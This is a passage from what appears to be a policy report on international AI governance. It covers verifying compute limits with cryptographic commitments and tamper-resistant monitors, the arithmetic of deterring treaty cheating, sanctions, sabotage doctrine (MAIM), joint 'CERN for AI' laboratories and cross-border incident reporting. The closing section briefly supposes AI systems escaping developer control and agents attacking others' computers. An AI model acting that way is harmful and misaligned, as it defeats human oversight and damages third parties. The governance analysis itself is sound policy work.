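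Scher nevertheless expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find secret projects. The Iraqi case partly supports this, because inspectors there began with leads from national governments. But countries with strong intelligence services choose what to share, and the other members may have no way to check it.

### Confirming a claim without seeing the secrets

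Companies will resist inspections that could expose their weights or their customers' data, and governments will worry about foreign spies. Nuclear inspections already deal with a milder version of this. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can restrict what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, provided that they can still establish what they came to check. For AI, Harack and colleagues propose a method that would keep the model and data hidden throughout:

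1. Equipment in the developer's data centre uses the model, code and data to calculate a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment. The same data always produces the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the data or, in practice, find different data that matches it.
2. The developer gives the string to the inspectors and keeps everything else.
3. For the check, the developer sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together. Computers there recalculate the string to confirm that nobody has changed the data.
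4. The inspectors add their tests, which they can keep secret so that the developer cannot prepare for them.
5. The computers run the tests and release only the results.

If a treaty banned certain biological data from training, a test could search a model's training data and report only whether it had found any. That yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model can take up 16 trillion bits. Thousands of tests could still reveal something useful to a rival, so the parties would also need to agree on which questions inspectors may ask and how often.

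Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has already run a small trial of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Because the participants were cooperating, the trial provides little evidence of how such a system would perform against a hostile government.

The commitment can prove that the developer has not changed the data since calculating the string, but not that the chips used that data. A dishonest developer could train one model and submit the records of another. To rule this out, the equipment that calculates the string has to observe the real computation, and both sides have to trust that equipment.

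Both the host country and the inspectors have reason to distrust a monitoring device. The host might fear that the device secretly copies data or could shut down the data centre, and the inspectors might fear that the host has altered it to always report compliance. Publishing the design would not resolve these fears, because the finished device could differ from it. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it.

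The parties could agree on a simple design and produce more devices than they need. The host would take apart a random selection, and the inspectors would install the rest in sealed cases and later open some of the cases to check for tampering. The devices would not need the most advanced chips, so the parties could use older manufacturing methods that are easier to supervise jointly. This would be slow and expensive, but if only one side trusted a device, the other could reject any result it disliked.

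### What a treaty signed now could check

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of rules on weapons that use AI to remain limited even then, because armed forces will not readily let rivals examine the software in their drones.

This forecast depends on governments funding research that may not succeed, and the delay creates another risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that chipmaking could spread to more companies in roughly the time it would take to develop hardware controls, especially as China builds up its own industry.

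A treaty signed in 2027 could check chip sales, large data centres and what employees say, but for most of what happens inside the chips it would rely on owners declaring their activity or letting inspectors read their code. These measures might expose a huge training run at a new site, but would probably miss a modest one on chips that a state already owned, unless someone involved reported it.

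## What would make states join and comply

An AI treaty would need penalties that governments fear or benefits they would hate to lose, because detecting a violation does not stop it. In 1993, the IAEA found that North Korea had made a false declaration, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon thirteen years later. The penalties or loss of benefits would have to take effect before a government gained from cheating.

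### The compliance calculation

Suppose a state would gain G by cheating, inspectors would detect the cheating with probability p, and detection would bring a penalty S. On average, cheating benefits the state when G is greater than p × S.

Suppose the gain from cheating, G, is 100 and the penalty if caught, S, is 150. If one inspection has a 0.3 chance of detecting the violation, the expected penalty is only 45, so a state still gains by cheating. Four independent inspections would all miss the violation with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.24, so the chance that at least one detects it is 0.76. That raises the expected penalty to 114, which is more than the state would gain.

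This assumes that the state keeps its gain even when inspectors catch it. If they catch it early enough to shut the project down, the state also loses the gain, so cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × S.

| Independent inspections | Chance of detection | Average result of cheating if the state keeps its gain | Average result if detection comes in time to stop the project |
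|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +55 | +25 |
| 2 | 0.51 | +23.5 | −27.5 |
| 3 | 0.66 | +1.5 | −64 |
| 4 | 0.76 | −14 | −90 |

Two timely inspections deter cheating more than four late ones. The inspections also have to be independent of one another. If four inspections all rely on the same chip register and the state has kept its secret chips off it, the last three are no more likely to find those chips than the first.

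### When the prize is too large

Cheating is much harder to deter if it could bring a decisive lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that advanced AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation by locating a rival's missile submarines or making a missile defence impenetrable. If G rises to 10,000 and S stays at 150, a state that would keep its gain after being caught will cheat even if detection is certain. If detection would stop the project, inspectors would need a 98.5 per cent chance of detecting it to deter cheating, which would take twelve independent inspections of the kind described above.

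A decisive lead in AI may never happen. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat attempts to gain one, and other analysts who think spies would soon erase any advantage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney write that the United States and China are probably only months apart. But a government that merely believes such a lead is possible has the same motive to cheat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which the first state to control human-level AI dominates every rival. Nuclear-style deterrence fails in this model because the loser cannot strike back, though this result depends largely on assuming total dominance.

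The time available to respond to cheating also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. In one example, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a government from advancing secretly, although if it tried anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Because both countries keep adding compute during the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months after two years.

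In the model, the agreement stops being worthwhile in month 19, when monitoring strict enough to deter cheating begins to cost more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 32, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The payoffs are invented, so these figures are not forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests that a pause should limit chips as well as training, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

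A treaty can also reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when the first state to break it gains the least. An agreement that both sides could abandon quickly might therefore be more stable than it looks, because if one side broke it, the other could resume the restricted work shortly after.

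### Chips, cloud services and trade

Cutting off the supply of chips would target AI most directly, but it would work slowly because the chips a state already owns would keep running. If other countries' compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, then after two years a state that received no new chips would have a sixteenth of the compute of a country it once matched. That would cripple a long programme but might not stop a single secret training run. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, could cut off a customer the same day. This would hurt countries that rent their compute, but the leading powers own most of theirs.

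The United States has already used much of this penalty against China. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A state that cannot buy the chips even when it complies has less to lose by cheating. Washington could instead offer to relax its controls in return for inspections, but the extra chips would make a later violation easier. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, since it refines most of the world's supply and restricted exports of several during the 2025 tariff dispute.

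Wider trade sanctions would do more damage, including to the countries that imposed them. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues reviewed 204 uses of economic sanctions and judged about a third at least partly successful, though other scholars have counted far fewer successes. Most of the targets were much weaker than the countries sanctioning them, so sanctions against the United States or China would probably succeed less often.

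### Referral to the Security Council

The UN Security Council can require every member state to impose sanctions. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. The Council could therefore punish a small country that hid a data centre if none of the five protected it, but it could not punish the United States or China, since either could veto the resolution.

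Diplomats found a partial way around the veto in the case of Iran. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council lifted the sanctions but agreed that they would return 30 days after a party to the deal reported a serious breach, unless it voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

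An AI treaty could copy the rule, but the United States and China would have to agree in advance that it would apply to them. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can also weaken enforcement later, as Russia did in March 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009.

Finke considers a pessimistic case in which states cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure. Great powers would then face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to states that still need to trade with others, so a government that expected superintelligence to make it self-sufficient might not care about its reputation.

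### The threat of sabotage

States could also threaten to attack an AI project themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that powerful states would rather sabotage a rival's project than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might start by covertly disrupting training runs and escalate to attacking data centres.

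Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens a strike before the rival succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing their successors without human involvement. They think sabotage is feasible because large data centres are hard to put underground and most AI companies have poor security.

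Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, object that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the compliance calculation, sabotage removes G but adds almost nothing to S, so the state may as well pursue its programme. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still slow a race, because developers would have to spend heavily on protection, and that it would steer them away from the riskiest methods. This is a weaker claim than saying that MAIM would prevent superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect deterrence to delay AI rather than halt it. They warn that if developers learned to withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would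 remain.

Governments would also have to know when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the US government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a new algorithm. Senior American officials said the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them with its R1 model in January 2025. A government that expected a sudden breakthrough might attack early because waiting for better evidence seemed more dangerous.

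Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, but preparing for sabotage would make it easier for states to act on a mistake. The two sides also disagree about how much warning there would be. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks AI systems improving themselves could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

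Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, has been compared with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The IAEA also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025. Sabotage can therefore end the inspections that would show what survived.

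Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers "protective actions" against states that pursue superintelligence, and its notes allow narrowly targeted airstrikes if all diplomacy has failed. They argue that stating this threat openly would strengthen deterrence and make the power harder to misuse. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, instead proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience.

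### Access, safety help and money

A benefit that a state would lose if caught cheating works like an additional penalty. If membership brought benefits worth 60 in the earlier example, the total penalty for being caught would rise from 150 to 210. Two inspections would then produce an expected penalty of 107, which is enough to deter cheating even if the state keeps its gain. Without the benefits, deterrence would take four inspections.

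Getting states to join and comply requires benefits that other members can withdraw. Those members could cut off online access to a model or to rented compute within a day, but they could not recall chips they had sold or model weights that people had downloaded. Access would also be a weak incentive if a state could get a similar model from a country outside the agreement.

Help with safety is easier for rivals to exchange, because each is better off if the other keeps control of its AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the US and Chinese governments to share best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models. In Gan's model, verified safety research by both sides extends cooperation from month 19 to about month 25. But some safety methods also make models more useful, so governments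 might keep the best methods to themselves.

Poorer countries mostly lack money, computing power and trained staff. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to provide skills, data and affordable compute. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that he described this as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion. Nine months later, Berliner Zeitung noted, the Bridgetown text still contained no firm pledges.

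The fund's $3 billion would buy 100,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each, about enough for one very large data centre, with nothing left for the building, electricity or training. The fund could still make a real difference to countries with almost no compute. But as proposed, it would do little for compliance, because recipients would have no agreement to keep.

### What worked in the Montreal Protocol

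The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined trade limits with funding. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed at first. The treaty required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members and later to stop exporting to them, so countries that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers.

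China and India would not join the Montreal Protocol without financial help. In 1990, members agreed on a fund of $160 million over three years, which would rise to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion to help developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and the treaty gave them an extra ten years to do so. Every UN member now belongs to the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it originally targeted.

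Some of the conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success also exist in AI. A few companies make the most advanced chips, as a few made most CFCs, so members could pressure countries that stayed out. The protocol's fund was also small compared with the harm it helped to prevent.

The economics of phasing out CFCs, however, were much easier than those of restricting AI. Chemical companies could develop substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of revenue at DuPont, the largest producer. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier models, and no safer product can fully replace them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs, even if no other country took part. A country that stops AI development alone avoids some danger but may fall behind a rival. Gan cites the economist Scott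 Barrett's view that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each member.

CFC emissions can also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply without trade sanctions. But those producers appear to have been companies breaking Chinese law, whereas a government that secretly trained a model would not want to expose its own violation. Foreign scientists also could not detect the model by sampling the air.

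A similar bargain for AI would therefore work best on countries that need chips and help but have no frontier developers. It would have the least effect on the United States and China, whose cooperation matters most.

### Could the United States and China go first?

The United States and China together control about nine-tenths of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures, so an agreement between just the two of them would reach most of it. They would also have fewer interests to reconcile than 190 governments.

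The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, after years of failed negotiations. More than 100 countries soon signed, most of which had no nuclear tests to give up. France and China, which were building their own arsenals, refused. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Countries trying to build their own frontier AI industries might stay out of an AI agreement for the same reason.

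So far, the United States and China have agreed only on modest steps. They accepted a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, and in Shenzhen they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States would not permit "globalist" regulation of AI.

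American sceptics add that a slowdown would favour China. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that China knows it is behind and would benefit if others slowed down while it caught up. This objection is weaker in Gan's model, where the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and so needs 12 months to close a six-month gap after the leader stops. But the 81 per cent figure comes from the model's assumptions rather than from measurements of China, and a country that relied more on its own research would catch up faster.

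The United States and China could not control the chip supply without Taiwan and the Netherlands. A workable sequence might begin with the two powers sharing incident reports and testing methods. The chip-producing economies could then help track chip sales, and the group could offer other states compute and funding in return for inspections. Finke expects members to press outsiders to join, and at present they could do so effectively because most countries depend on them for chips and models. That pressure will weaken if chip production spreads before they reach an agreement.

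## Developing advanced AI in one joint international laboratory

States that do not trust one another to hold back from developing advanced AI could develop it together in a laboratory that several of them own. Supporters usually call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase. The most important difference between these concepts for international oversight is whether private companies could keep building frontier models alongside the laboratory.

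### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The most modest version is a shared centre for safety research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, was an early supporter, and in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* he recalls promoting the idea in a TED talk. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests that such a centre could produce things companies have little reason to pay for, such as public tests of how reliable models are. But the centre would depend on companies to share their strongest models, as would the AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues. Chatham House adds that good researchers may not want to work somewhere that learns of each advance late.

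Others use "CERN for AI" to mean a regional computing facility. CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, has used the phrase since 2018 for publicly owned infrastructure and research, according to its *CERN for AI*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen adopted it in February 2025 for "gigafactories", very large data centres that European researchers and companies would share. By November 2026 the EU planned seven of them and was raising about €30 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, a Commission spokeswoman called the comparison with CERN symbolic and said the project was normally meant for EU countries, which would leave out Switzerland, CERN's host. Sharing computers also does not coordinate what people build with them.

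A third version would build advanced models in competition with private ones. *Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank CFG, proposes a laboratory for EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and eventually work on the world's most advanced systems. The physicist Giorgio Parisi has proposed a smaller public research centre, which Italy's Democratic Party supports, according to Il Riformista's *CERN per l’IA, Bonaldi*.

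Seven countries, including France, Germany and Italy, launched something close to a joint international laboratory on 2 December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes the European Future AI Initiative as a non-profit laboratory owned by a consortium of states. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The states are considering adding 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running constantly. If these were H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimated that training a single model, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

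The laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its founders mainly want to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese providers, so it is more a new competitor than a form of oversight.

The last version would replace all private frontier development. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, makes a milder case for pooling work across companies and countries. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he compares AI development today to a world where one person has to make each building alone. The two detailed designs below would also ban frontier training outside the project.

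### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed CERN's convention in 1953, and it took effect the next year. CERN had 25 members by mid-2025. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but has a single vote. The council makes most decisions by simple majority. Members contribute according to national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total and Bulgaria pays less than 1 per cent, although their votes count equally.

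Large members tolerate this partly because they give up little. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, its most commercially valuable invention, in 1993, so it earned almost nothing from it. Particle physicists study energies far beyond those in any weapon or consumer product, so a government loses little when a rival reads their papers. Britain was already building nuclear weapons when it joined CERN, and it kept that work in its own laboratories.

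Frontier AI has no such separation. The same model might help design a drug, write commercial software and plan a cyberattack, and a rival that obtained its weights could use it for all three. A joint laboratory would spread dangerous abilities if it published everything, so its members might keep the results secret, but then they would have to decide who could use them, which CERN's members have never had to do.

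### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for an international monopoly on dangerous technology is a failed 1946 plan for nuclear work. In January of that year, the new UN General Assembly set up a commission to control atomic energy. Two months later, a group advising the US State Department proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Countries could run safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence.

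The advisers thought inspection alone would fail because inspectors would have to work out whether a national plant was secretly serving a weapons programme. If no country could lawfully run such a plant, finding one would prove a violation. A ban on frontier training outside one laboratory would work the same way, since inspectors would have to find an unauthorised run but not establish its purpose.

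The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN commission in June. His revisions required that violators face swift punishment and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then negotiate controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

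Baruch's sequence required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its research while the United States still had bombs and a friendly majority in the UN. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Neither government acted as if it expected agreement. The United States tested bombs in the Pacific during the talks, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

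Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. The dispute over whether the United States should disarm before or after controls were in place would recur with AI, because a US-led laboratory would mean asking China to stop frontier training while Americans kept the strongest models. China is also much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons then, so it would have more to give up.

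### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single laboratory for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Outside it, members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They would also keep a directory of advanced chips, restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement and require cloud companies to block larger runs. Specialised AI, such as programs that read medical scans, could continue as before.

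TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* presents the consortium as a possible "CERN for AI". But CERN has never had a legal monopoly. The American laboratory Fermilab competed with it for decades, and CERN eventually led the field because nobody else paid for as large a machine.

The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and look for designs that people can understand and keep within known limits. Once researchers had proved that such a model was safe, they would gradually make it more capable. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence yet for these safer designs. The laboratory might therefore spend years producing nothing its members could use, while their companies pressed for an end to the ban.

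Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The most sensitive computers would have no internet connection. Staff would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that secrecy on this scale is possible because the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people without the public knowing about it. Soviet spies did know, however. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the bomb's design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

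Even safety research would have to stay secret at first. If the laboratory found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, someone could apply the method to the largest models and make them far more capable. Members would instead receive finished results, starting with scientific discoveries that cost almost nothing to copy, such as the protein structures that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts. Many countries could join the ban and share the benefits, but few would see the most advanced research, so most would have to trust a laboratory they could not inspect. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address the plan's political feasibility.

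### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

The members of Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide satellite communications system, had very unequal power. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government could have built the system alone but wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly serving mainly rich countries. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

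Members invested in Intelsat and paid to use it. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and access to technical information. An American company managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. The most important decisions also needed 12.5 per cent from other members. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it alone.

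Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding. Its founders had agreed on terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them, and in 1973 new agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Regional satellite systems and undersea cables later took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model, though it calls its support for an international project tentative. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. The table shows how shares would be divided.

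| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree to stop frontier training | 10%, half split equally and half by population |
| Later members, including companies | Up to 23%, for sale in stages |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing model weights, putting a model into use or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block such a decision.

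The two-thirds vote might be a weaker check than it looks. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the entire 23 per cent and the votes of the remaining shareholders counted in proportion, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. It could then reach two-thirds by itself, and only the need for the founders' consent would restrain it.

Forethought also proposes technical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would protect the weights better in storage than in use, because a data centre has to hold them in usable form while it runs the model,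 and a host government could try to seize them then.

Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the profits. The rest would lose all AI-related trade. China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to found the project with it. Leaving China out at the start makes the plan easier for the United States to accept and harder for China, as with the Baruch Plan.

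Intelsat's members also did not have to share military systems, because their armed forces had their own satellites. An AGI system could serve both civilians and soldiers, so members of a joint laboratory would have to share military capabilities as well. The promise to renegotiate might also be less reliable. In 1964, Intelsat's members expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, but a country that controlled AGI might grow stronger and see no reason to give up votes.

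### One project or several

A single project could end the race between companies, and Forethought argues that pooled resources would give it enough of a lead to pause for months at dangerous points. To gain that lead, however, the project would conduct training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would bring AGI sooner. If China stayed outside and had the chips to continue, the project might replace the race between companies with one between blocs. Enforcing the project's monopoly would also require the same verification as a treaty that bans frontier training.

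A joint laboratory could be more or less secure against theft than several separate projects. Suppose each of three independent projects has a 10 per cent chance of having its model stolen over some period. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A single project with the same protection would have a 10 per cent chance, but it would hold everyone's best work, so spies would concentrate on it. If that raised the chance above 27 per cent, the single project would be less secure than the three. An international staff could also increase the risk, since more governments would have people inside.

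The same arithmetic applies to accidents if any one uncontrollable system would be a catastrophe, because three developers would have three chances to build one. If people could still contain such a system, having several developers would help, because one might notice a flaw that another had missed or supply a safe model for the response. A single laboratory that chose the wrong method would have no rival to show its mistake. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction.

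A single project would also concentrate power in whoever ran it, since nobody else would have a comparable model. Competing projects limit that power but give each developer a reason to neglect safety. Several projects under common safety rules therefore look like the better choice, unless a single failure would be irreversible and states can reliably detect secret training. Whether a failure would be irreversible is disputed, and states cannot yet reliably detect secret training.

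### What a joint laboratory would cost

CERN's members contribute about 1.3 billion Swiss francs ($1.6 billion) a year. A laboratory that wanted to compete with the leading AI companies would need much more. The largest AI data centres approached one gigawatt of power in 2026. In 2025 the investment firm Bernstein estimated that a site of this size costs about $35 billion, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put it at $50 billion to $60 billion. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would add about $0.5 billion a year, and 2,000 staff at an average of $1 million each would add $2 billion a year. Building the site and running the laboratory for three years would therefore cost between $43 billion and $68 billion.

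| Project | Cost per year | Compared with CERN |
|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative, over €1 billion in its first phase | About €0.2 billion if spread over five years | One-seventh |
| Parisi's research centre | €0.7–1 billion at first | One-half to seven-tenths |
| CFG's laboratory, €30–35 billion over three years | €10–12 billion | 7 to 8 times |
| One-gigawatt laboratory, by the estimate above | $14–23 billion | 9 to 14 times |

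CFG's *EU needs a CERN moment* points out that its figure equals a third of the EU's seven-year research fund. The figure is close to the low end of the estimate for a single site, and the leading companies have several sites and keep expanding them. Even CERN's proposed next collider, a 91-kilometre ring, would cost about $19 billion, according to Briefly's *What a $1-billion pledge means for CERN's ambitious supercollider plans*. That is less than the cheapest one-gigawatt data centre. Forethought projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Under its division of shares, the United States would pay $520 billion of that and the other eight founders $150 billion together.

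A monopoly could spend much less, because it would have no competitors to keep up with. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about 14 million chip-hours to do this, which would cost $28 million at $2 an hour. Experiments and failed runs would multiply that cost, but a budget the size of CERN's could still cover the early work that Hausenloy and colleagues describe. Compensating AI companies and their investors might cost more, because they have put hundreds of billions of dollars into a business that the monopoly would largely close to them.

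## Reporting and responding to AI incidents across borders

No treaty, certificate or joint laboratory would prevent every accident, so states also need a way to warn one another when an AI system does serious damage or escapes its developer's control. Incident notification means a duty or channel for doing this. A complete response has six steps:

1. The developer or a victim detects that something has gone wrong.
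2. Whoever detects it tells a government.
3. That government compares the incident with a threshold and, if it is serious enough, tells other states.
4. Experts from the affected states and the developer work out what happened.
5. Someone contains the incident by stopping the model or cutting it off from its targets.
6. Investigators publish an account so that others can prevent a repeat.

Containment often has to come before the joint assessment. A company that sees its agents attacking a stranger's computers should stop them even if it doesn't yet know why they are doing it.

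### The nuclear convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government did not admit the accident until that evening. By September, states had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect the next month.

The state where an accident happens must report it if radioactive material may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another country. It must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then send details such as the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather and any protective measures. Every member keeps a contact point that can answer at any hour.

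The convention sets no deadline in hours and does not define "significance", so the state with the most to hide is the first to judge whether an accident must be reported. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that no government had reported. Scientists later concluded that it probably came from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, but Russia denied this. The levels over most of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if Mayak was the source.

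With AI, it is harder to decide which state should have the duty to report an incident. For example, an American company's agent could run in an Irish data centre and break into a Brazilian bank. The developer's home state is probably the best choice, because the developer has the records of what the agent did. Neighbouring states also cannot detect an AI accident the way Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident from its fallout. The bank might find signs of an intruder in its logs but be unable to tell whose model it was.

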